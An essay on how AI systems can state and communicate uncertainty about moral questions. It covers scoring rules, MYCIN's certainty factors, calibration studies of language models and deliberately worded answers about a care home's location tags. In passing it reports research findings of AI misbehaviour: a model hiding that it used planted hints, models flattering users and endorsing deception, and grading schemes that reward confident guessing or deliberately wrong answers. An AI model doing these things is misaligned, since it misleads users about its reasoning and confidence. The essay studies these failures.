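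In the care home example, with a belief of 0.3 that tags are permissible and 0.2 that they are wrong, the two Brier penalties add up to 0.53 if tags are permissible and 0.73 if they are wrong. Philippe Smets would split the uncommitted 0.5 equally, giving 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the total penalty by 0.125 in both cases.

### The replies

Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, showed that Lindley's conclusion was too sweeping, because some belief functions do convert into probabilities. For example, squaring every probability in a distribution gives a belief function. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become beliefs of 0.36 and 0.16, with 0.48 uncommitted, and taking square roots recovers the originals. This exception matters little, since such a belief function contains no more information than the original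 probabilities. More importantly, they point out that if the grader combines penalties in some way other than adding them, the best numbers may not convert into probabilities at all.

In *Scoring Rules for Belief Functions and Imprecise Probabilities*, Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni grade a belief against what we end up *knowing*. The target is 1 if what we learn proves the claim and 0 if it doesn't, even if the claim is true. This adds a third possible result to the care home's case.

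| Stated for "permissible" and "wrong" | We learn that tags are permissible | We learn that tags are wrong | We learn neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.505 |

The second row no longer beats the first in every column. Corsi and colleagues proved that, under this rule, the belief functions are exactly the forecasts that no other forecast beats in every case. This fits Judea Pearl's view that a belief function gives the chance that the evidence proves a claim. But if nobody ever settles whether tags are permissible, the last column always applies, and a system would get the best score by stating 0 and 0, however good its arguments were.

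The last column could also stand for a question that has no answer. Molinari extends Lindley's argument to logics in which a claim and its negation can both fail to be true. A system could then give 0.35 to "permissible", 0.25 to "wrong", and the other 0.4 to there being no fact of the matter. So Lindley's argument can allow for unsettled values, but only if the system can assign a probability to their being unsettled.

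Glenn Shafer himself replied that the evidence often can't support the numbers that probability requires. Shafer (1982), in *Lindley's Paradox*, discusses a glass fragment on a suspect's clothes that matches a broken window. The strength of the match depends on how common such glass is. A survey of 939 pieces of window glass suggested odds of about 500 to 1 in favour of a match, while a survey of 551 fragments from men's suits at a dry cleaner's suggested less than 150 to 1. Shafer didn't think either survey was clearly the right one, and wanted degrees of belief that reflected this. He didn't object to counting frequencies where possible, and in his later response to critics he accepts that an expert system used repeatedly under steady conditions can build up its own record of them.

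Lindley answered, as Peter Cheeseman later did with his digit-printing machine, that for a single bet only the probability matters, however weak the evidence behind it. Lindley added that the strength of the evidence can matter for other questions, such as whether two balls drawn from an urn of red and black balls will have the same colour. If half the balls are known to be red, the probability is 1/2. If every proportion of red is equally likely, the probability is 2/3, because the urn may hold mostly one colour. A system could therefore show how weak its evidence is by answering questions about several cases together. If it doesn't know whether dignity outweighs safety, it should expect its verdicts on tags in fifty care homes to be either mostly right or mostly wrong.

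I think Lindley has the stronger case when someone will eventually check the claim. His argument is much weaker when nobody will, because "however things turn out" then refers to results we never get.

### Certainty factors and the missing prior

MYCIN's certainty factors (CFs) have a more basic problem, since they measure how much evidence changes a belief, while outcomes can only test the resulting belief. On David Heckerman's scale, a CF of 0.9 is a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.91 but a prior of 0.01 to only 0.09. Among a program's conclusions with a CF of 0.9, almost any percentage could therefore be true, even if every rule were correct. Scoring the second case as a forecast of 0.9 would give an average Brier penalty of 0.74, compared with 0.08 for the correct posterior. Lindley's formula can't correct this, because it always converts the same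 number into the same probability.

Expert witnesses face the same problem in court. Lindley advised forensic scientists to state how probable their findings would be if the suspect were guilty and if the suspect were innocent, and to leave the prior odds to the jury. His example of what can go wrong was the Collins case, a Californian robbery trial that depended on how few couples matched the witnesses' description. Lindley thought the likelihood ratio was large and fairly sound, but that the final odds of guilt were modest because the prior odds were so small.

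We can test a likelihood ratio without a prior. If the ratio is ten, for example, we can check patient records to see whether the finding is ten times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it. We can't test moral arguments this way because we have no comparable set of cases with known answers.

### Language models on questions with an answer key

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, or by writing a figure such as "80 percent" in its answer. In 2022 Anthropic researchers found that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on part of one such test was 0.007 before the training that turned the model into a chatbot, and 0.074 afterwards. The small gap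 before that training isn't surprising, because the standard method of training a model to predict text uses a strictly proper scoring rule.

The confidence that models state in writing has been less reliable. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, appeared in early 2025, the leading models answered fewer than 10 percent correctly and had calibration errors above 70 percent. The organisers had selected questions that models got wrong, so the exam makes overconfidence look worse than it is in ordinary use. Later models have answered far more of the questions correctly.

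Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to be better calibrated than other models. In 2025, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The same year, Zhiting Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models were still typically overconfident. They often stated more than 85 percent confidence even in wrong answers, and deeper reasoning made the overconfidence worse. The two findings are compatible because a model can be better calibrated than others and still be overconfident.

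Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary grading causes part of the problem. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer one got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model first.

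"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and a penalty of t / (1 - t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure should then decline, because answering would score 0.6 - 0.4 × 3 = -0.6 on average, while one that is 80 percent sure should answer, because it would average 0.2.

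*Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues, adds a scoring rule to the training reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.6 - 0.28 = 0.32 when the stated confidence is 0.8, and 0.36 when it is 0.6.

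With the Brier penalty, a model that states its true chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it does best by choosing its most likely answer. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 avoids the penalty but earns 0. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can make the deliberately wrong answer the better choice. A coin-flip answer would then earn 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0.

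On questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 after training with the new reward. On mathematics, the gaps were 0.26 and 0.10. Accuracy was about the same with either reward. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model to state its confidence honestly, as long as someone can mark each answer right or wrong.

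### Grading against what people say

Statisticians often make claims that nobody can check, such as what the exact average of a population is. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, acknowledges this and suggests grading predictions about future observations instead. A developer could do the same with moral claims by replacing a claim such as "tags are permissible" with a prediction about something observable.

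The simplest replacement is the spread of human answers. If a system says that 70 percent of adults in a country would accept the tags, we can check that with a survey. The Brier score works here too, because a system predicting the answer of one person chosen at random gets its best expected score by stating the true share.

Researchers who study moral disagreement often want something other than the share of people who chose each label. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and pieces of news articles. Each label recorded whether a text expressed one of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The labellers often disagreed. Skorski and Landowska assumed that each text has a true label and that each person has their own rates of missing a value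 and of seeing one that isn't there. They then estimated the true labels and the error rates together instead of taking a majority vote.

Suppose 20 percent of texts express care, and three people with the average error rates from the study label one text. If two of them say yes, the text has a 0.76 probability of expressing care. If only one does, the probability is 0.29. These probabilities differ from the shares of yes labels, 0.67 and 0.33, because the method assumes that someone made a mistake when labellers disagree. It also treats the labels as independent evidence, so it would be overconfident if the labellers had learned the same mistake from their training.

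Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the best quarter of labellers. On average, the models missed a value in 19.4 percent of the texts that expressed it, compared with 52.7 percent for people. They wrongly labelled a value as present in 16.1 percent of the texts that didn't express it, compared with 10.1 percent for people. The 52.7 percent is the program's estimate, since there was no separate answer key. An outside expert reviewed some texts where the models had found more moral content than people had and agreed with the models in most cases, but those texts were chosen for that disagreement.

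Assuming a true label is reasonable here because the question was whether a text *expresses* a value. "Stand with our troops" expresses loyalty whether or not loyalty is a good reason to support a war. If we used the same method to judge whether an act is right, it would count a minority's moral views as errors.

If we keep the share itself as the target, the system makes no such judgment, but it also learns nothing about who is right. A system perfectly calibrated to public opinion in 1800 would have stated high confidence in many claims about slavery and the status of women that almost nobody now accepts. The share also depends on whom we ask. Families, residents and nurses could each give a different one, so somebody has to choose which group the system should predict.

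### Grading against deliberation

First reactions to location tags may rest on a misunderstanding of what the tags record. A system could therefore predict what people would say after learning the facts and hearing the other side. Organisers of deliberative polls already collect such data. They survey a random group, give its members briefing papers and time to discuss the issue with each other and with experts, and survey them again. Before the second survey, a system could predict the results, and a developer could then grade the prediction with the Brier score.

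This measures which opinions survive a particular weekend of discussion. Other briefing papers or another moderator might have produced a different result, and discussion can lead a group to a mistaken conclusion. Many philosophers would prefer to know what people would believe after unlimited reflection, as in the letter from Susan's future self about the moral status of chimpanzees. But that is again a quantity we can't observe. A developer can approach it only by trying several kinds of deliberation and checking whether they lead to similar answers.

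### Grading against coherence

A third approach uses no human answers and looks for verdicts that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tests a method called Internal Coherence Maximization on four older open models. The method starts with random labels on a few examples, such as "true" or "false" for "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". It then proposes labels for more examples, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the total score improves. The score rises when the model can predict each label from all the others, and falls when labels contradict each other, for instance by ranking A above B and B above A.

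Alizadeh and colleagues then compared the labels with human ones. On 2,024 everyday judgments, the method's labels matched people's at least 81 percent of the time for every model, more often than those from the chatbot versions of the same models. On a second benchmark, the results depended on the type of question. Mistral-7B, a small model, rose from 67 to 96 percent on common-sense morality, but only from 49 to 60 percent on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

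These results are striking for a method that uses no human labels. They suggest that the models had already learned a good deal from their training text about what people approve of. They don't show that coherence finds moral truth, because the test again measured agreement with people. The second benchmark also excluded ambiguous items, for example by requiring four of five raters to agree. A score of 96 percent on the remaining items is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on questions like the care home's, where raters would disagree.

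Coherence can't distinguish a set of moral views from its reverse, because a set of labels without contradictions still has none if we swap "better" and "worse" throughout. Alizadeh and colleagues note the criticism that methods based on consistency alone can pick out an irrelevant feature that happens to satisfy the rules. Their method adds mutual prediction to address this, which helps because the model has learned how people normally use the words. But a model could predict its labels just as well from "what polite people say" as from "what is right", and the two give the same answers on most everyday questions.

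The method did well on a test of social bias for a related reason. The test had 8,094 statements about whether particular groups have particular human rights, and the method got 4.1 percent of them wrong, compared with 9.85 percent for the chatbots. The correct response was the same for every group, so a method that favours uniform answers had an advantage. It would lose this advantage where fairness requires treating people differently.

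### The same story told differently

If a verdict changes when someone rewords the question, we know that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Another model rewrote the posts. Some versions changed a trivial detail, and others retold the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and found that all kept the central conflict.

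The researchers also varied the procedure on a smaller sample. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (the part of the input where a developer sets a model's general behaviour), or gave the model the story with no instructions. The table shows how often the verdict changed. Its first column gives the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

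| Model | Nothing changed | Trivial edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts about as often as chance. Changing the point of view clearly had more effect, and 58 percent of all the changes caused by rewriting reversed whether the narrator was to blame. The last three columns probably exaggerate the effect of procedure, because their sample had equal numbers of each verdict and so half of it consisted of the two least stable, "no one" and "everyone". In the full set of posts, rewriting changed 54 percent of the "no one" verdicts but only 8.9 percent of the "other person"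 ones. For the final column, another model translated free-form advice into a verdict, and two people doing the same agreed only 66 percent of the time.

Some changes in a model's verdict may also be reasonable. A narrator who adds "I don't think I did anything wrong here" reveals something about their attitude. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Adding that sentence, which the researchers had designed to win sympathy, led three of the four models to switch from blaming no one to blaming him.

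Using the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, which is harder to defend. The explanations also became slightly more assertive, with fewer words like "perhaps" relative to words like "clearly". Repeating a question doesn't reveal the whole problem, since GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1 percent of posts but changed 17.2 percent of its verdicts when the point of view changed. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts on the smaller sample, so we can't yet treat a model's own deliberation as a stable target.

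These figures set a minimum for the models' error rate. If retelling a story doesn't change who was at fault, then a model that gives different verdicts on the two versions must be wrong on at least one. Changes in point of view altered 24.3 percent of verdicts overall, so the average error rate across the original and retold versions must be at least 12 percent, whatever the right answers are. It could be far higher, because a model may also be wrong where its verdicts agree.

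The Brier score leads to a similar result for stated confidence. Suppose a system gives tags a 0.9 chance of being permissible under one wording and 0.3 under another. Saying 0.6 both times would have lowered its average penalty by 0.09, whether or not tags are permissible. This argument is like Lindley's, and it needs no answer key. A developer could therefore put each moral question to a system in several wordings, report the average answer, and treat a wide spread as a warning. The average would still be wrong if every wording led the system to the same mistake.

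## Telling people how sure a system is about a moral question

After measuring how steady a model's moral verdicts are, a developer still has to decide what to tell the person who asked. The MYCIN team argued about a similar choice in February 1976, when they discussed how exactly to define the certainty factors (CFs) in their rules.

Jan Aikins feared that strict definitions would put off specialists elsewhere, while Victor Yu welcomed their objections. Aikins thought a certainty factor (CF) should give doctors only a rough "commonsense referent" for how valid a rule was, because otherwise the team would spend time looking for the "right" CF for each rule instead of adding medical knowledge.

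Yu asked what this "mystical" referent was. Yu wrote that adding a rule to MYCIN was easy but justifying one was not, and that a doctor in Boston would find it easier to write a compatible rule if the numbers had fixed reference points. In response to the complaint about wasted time, Yu referred Aikins to the verses in Matthew about the man who built his house on sand. But in the exchange, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints, Yu also conceded that this precision was unnecessary if physicians already agreed closely on the certainty factors, as Shortliffe believed.

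Yu assumed that a doctor who objected to a CF might have data. Someone who objects to a moral verdict may have no data, and can then only dispute the reasons for it. Physicians could dispute MYCIN's reasons because it showed them its rules. They could type WHY when the program asked a question, or HOW after it reached a conclusion, and it would print in English the rules it had actually used. Language models can write reasons too, but those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers planted hints in test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one.

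### Words or numbers

MYCIN's streptococcus rule expressed its strength in both words and a number, as "suggestive evidence (.7)". There is a good case for using both, because people read words like "probably" very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

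Readers can misinterpret probability words even when the words are defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took the IPCC's phrases to mean something much closer to 50 percent than it intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

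"Probably permissible" is harder still, because both words are vague. One reader may take "permissible" to mean that nobody could reasonably object, while another may take it to mean that the alternatives are worse. MYCIN's designers had a smaller version of this problem when the program asked whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". Rule authors could write a clarification, which the physician could see by typing a question mark, but the team admitted that it could not guarantee a shared meaning.

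Numbers can suggest more precision than anyone has. MYCIN stored its certainty factors on a scale with 1,000 steps, but the team suspected that experts often chose 0.8 because it "might seem less binding than 0.9", so the number partly recorded the expert's reluctance to commit. A model that reports 83 percent confidence in a moral claim has the same problem. If rewording the question moves its answer between 60 and 90 percent, it should report that range or "roughly 8 in 10, but this depends on how you ask".

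A model's stated confidence also needs some connection to what happens inside the model. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites work in which GPT-3 learned to state confidence levels, such as "90% confidence", that were well calibrated and seemed to draw on its internal states. But the questions were arithmetic, so the researchers could mark every answer and train on the results. On a moral question, a model may only have learned how confident people usually sound. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the third-person retellings that changed many verdicts also made the explanations slightly more assertive, so a confident tone did not indicate a stable verdict.

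### What readers do with expressed doubt

In 2024, Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI system expresses uncertainty. They asked 404 people medical questions, and most could consult answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People seemed to get more questions right because they accepted fewer wrong answers from the system, though they still accepted some.

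Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to match the models' internal confidence, readers judged the models' accuracy better.

Both experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a drop in trust was deserved. An experiment on a moral question can show that a phrase made people less willing to follow the advice, but not whether they were right to be.

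### Who gets the kidney

People often hesitate over moral choices, and a system that never hesitates can make a hard question look easy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested nine language models by asking them to give a single kidney to one of two patients. The descriptions gave each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before the diagnosis. People had judged the same 14 pairs of patients in earlier research. The patients differed in only one attribute in nine pairs, and the other five pairs required a trade-off. Each model went through the full set 60 times.

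People chose against the majority for a given pair 17.3 percent of the time. The eight models with reported figures went against their own usual answers between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of the time, depending on the model. One pair consisted of an 18-year-old without children and a 32-year-old with two, neither of whom drank. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old all 60 times, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97 percent of the time. Someone who consulted only one of these models would have had no sign that the case was difficult.

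But a model can be consistent without being overconfident. A doctor who is 55 percent sure that the parent has the stronger claim should choose the parent every time. It also seems unfair to compare one model with a crowd of people who disagree. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed model answers the same kind of question repeatedly, so the spread of its answers matters. That is a fair reason to measure the spread, but I don't think a model should vary its choices to match the 17.3 percent, because that would leave some patients' treatment to chance.

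Testing whether a model expresses doubt when given the option is more informative. The researchers added a third option, "Flip a coin", and the models rarely chose it. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 never chose it at the lowest or highest setting of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it almost every time at the highest setting, but much of their output at that setting was gibberish.

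Choosing a coin flip is an imperfect sign of doubt, since someone may think a lottery is fair to two equally deserving patients. A definite choice can also hide doubt. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant compared a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years with a patient who had no dependents and would live 20. The participant chose the second, saying that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Seven others also settled hard cases by a single prominent feature.

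Dickerson and colleagues then tried to train models to reproduce people's hesitation. They used data from *Indecision Modeling* (2020), in which 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients and could flip a coin instead of choosing who got a kidney. The study excluded another 18 people who gave a kidney to a patient described as dead. Dickerson's team trained four smaller models on 30 of each person's decisions, then used them to predict the other 10.

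None of the four models had chosen to flip a coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips were on pairs where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models had no information about whose decision they were predicting, and people may differ on which cases are hard.

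A further test gave larger models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 47.5 percent without the examples to 44.5 percent with them. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 76 percent, so the examples contained useful information about when that person would hesitate, which GPT-4o failed to use. Newer models may do better.

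### Categories and moral reasons

Atf and Lewis propose replacing confidence scores with three levels of uncertainty, each tied to a moral principle. In their system, a program looks for signs of doubt in a language model's answer, such as the word "possibly", and labels its uncertainty low, medium or high. A fixed rule then decides what to do:

| Uncertainty | Principle | Response |
|---|---|---|
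| Low | Responsibility | A full answer with a disclaimer |
| Medium | Deference | A partial answer with a reference to an authority |
| High | Precaution | A warning and advice to consult an expert |

The user also sees a short reason in plain language. Atf and Lewis argue that people misread percentages and reason better with categories or with natural frequencies, such as "8 in 10 patients". But natural frequencies are numbers too, so this research supports writing numbers more clearly at least as much as dropping them.

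The evidence for the system is weak. Atf and Lewis tested it on 20 invented prompts, half medical and half legal, and it assigned the intended level of uncertainty to 10 of them. Eight of the prompts were meant to be "medium", so labelling every prompt "medium" would have got eight right. Every prompt received a response, but this only confirms that there was a rule for every label. The system also sent warnings for a quarter of the prompts about men and none of those about women, although the sample is too small to show much about bias. Atf and Lewis wanted to know whether the explanations would improve users' trust, but they didn't test the system with any users.

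One of the paper's own examples shows how a category of uncertainty can mislead. When asked whether Canada's new climate act *alone* will keep global warming below 1.5 °C, the system reports high uncertainty and refers the user to the IPCC. The answer is clearly no, because Canada produces less than 2 percent of the world's emissions.

This system's moral principles govern how to respond to doubt of any kind. If the doubt is itself moral, "consult an expert" is less helpful, because it isn't clear who the expert would be. A care home could ask an ethics committee about location tags, but the committee's members may disagree for the same reasons the families do.

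### What developers ask for

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to approach ethics as an open field of inquiry and to keep calibrated uncertainty across different moral views instead of adopting one theory. Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, and Anthropic considers answers kept vague to avoid controversy a failure of honesty. On divisive political issues, however, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself.

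OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) combines firm rules with defaults that users or developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Assume an objective point of view" as user-level principles. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the level that is easiest to override. A company that wants its chatbot to sound decisive may therefore be able to stop it from expressing uncertainty.

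Early versions of the Spec also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking is sensible for questions of fact, but it assumes that someone can eventually say which answer was right. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

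OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for relying on a chain of command. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reason for models not to overrule users on moral grounds, but it doesn't settle what a model should say when a user asks for moral advice. If a user asked for advice on a question like the care home's, the two companies' documents would probably lead to similar answers.

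Whether models follow these documents is harder to establish. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also got the highest score, so it may have passed answers because they resembled its own. Researchers did check the grading instructions against human judgments of sample answers.

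Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts were mostly simple everyday requests, with fewer than three on average for each part of the Spec, and the published results have no separate score for moral uncertainty. A model could do well on this test and still express far too much confidence about location tags. A better test would use moral questions where a model's verdict changes with the wording, and check whether its answers mention this.

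### One answer in separate parts

Suppose a woman asks whether a care home may make her mother wear a location tag. Her mother has dementia, can't consent, and walked out at night twice last month. A model replies that it is 80 percent confident this is permissible.

That figure could mean that the model is sure tags are acceptable if they work, and 80 percent sure that they work. It could also mean that the model is sure they work, and 80 percent sure that safety justifies the tracking. In the first case, the home could learn a lot by collecting data on the tags. In the second, more data on how well they work would hardly help. A more useful answer, with invented figures, might be:

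> A tag that your mother wears only at night seems acceptable, if the home reviews it after a month. Tags probably help. In homes like hers, staff found about 9 in 10 missing residents within an hour if they wore tags, and about 6 in 10 if they didn't. Those figures come from two small studies, so the real benefit could be half as large. The harder question is whether safety justifies tracking someone who can't agree to it. She may feel watched in her own home, and we can't learn from better data on tags how much that should count. People disagree about this. About 7 in 10 families in one survey accepted tags at night, but people in the early stages of dementia were evenly split. Without a tag, she could die of cold if she gets out in winter, whereas the most likely harm from wearing one is distress, and staff can take it off. My answer would change if she used to say she never wanted to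 be tracked, if the tag upsets her, or if a door alarm would keep her just as safe.

The daughter can now disagree with a particular part of the answer, as Yu wanted MYCIN's critics to do. The home can check the first figures against its own records, and the daughter probably knows better than anyone what her mother used to say. The answer gives no number for the moral judgment because she might treat it like a weather forecast, which has a track record. If she asks for a number, the model could give a range and explain that no such track record exists.

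### Hedging, length and flattery

The answer above gives a verdict and three discoveries that would reverse it. Some readers will still find it a long way of avoiding the question, but hedging is evasive when it doesn't help people decide, as with "this is a complex issue and opinions differ". Developers are under pressure to cut useful doubts as well as useless ones, because users can easily complain about an annoying caveat but have more trouble noticing that they needed one. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, partly in response to user feedback.

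The length is a drawback, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a long answer could be more persuasive than it should be. A model could begin with its verdict, the main doubt and what would change that verdict, then give the rest on request, much as MYCIN did when a physician typed HOW. It shouldn't leave out the risk of death to save space.

Even a careful answer can influence people more than they realise. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, and people tended to agree with whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing several plausible choices and how often people make each. This would at least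 reveal the disagreement, though telling a family that "7 in 10 families accept tags" also puts some pressure on them to accept.

A model could reduce its influence by asking the daughter what she thinks before it gives a verdict, but it might then tell her what she wants to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, so training on user ratings could make models more flattering.

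The daughter's opinion should sometimes change the answer. If she says her mother hated being watched, that is evidence about what her mother would want. If she says she hopes the answer is yes, that shows what she wants but doesn't make the tag more acceptable. A developer could test this by adding "I hope the answer is yes" to one copy of the question and "I hope the answer is no" to another, and checking that the verdict and the stated confidence stay the same.
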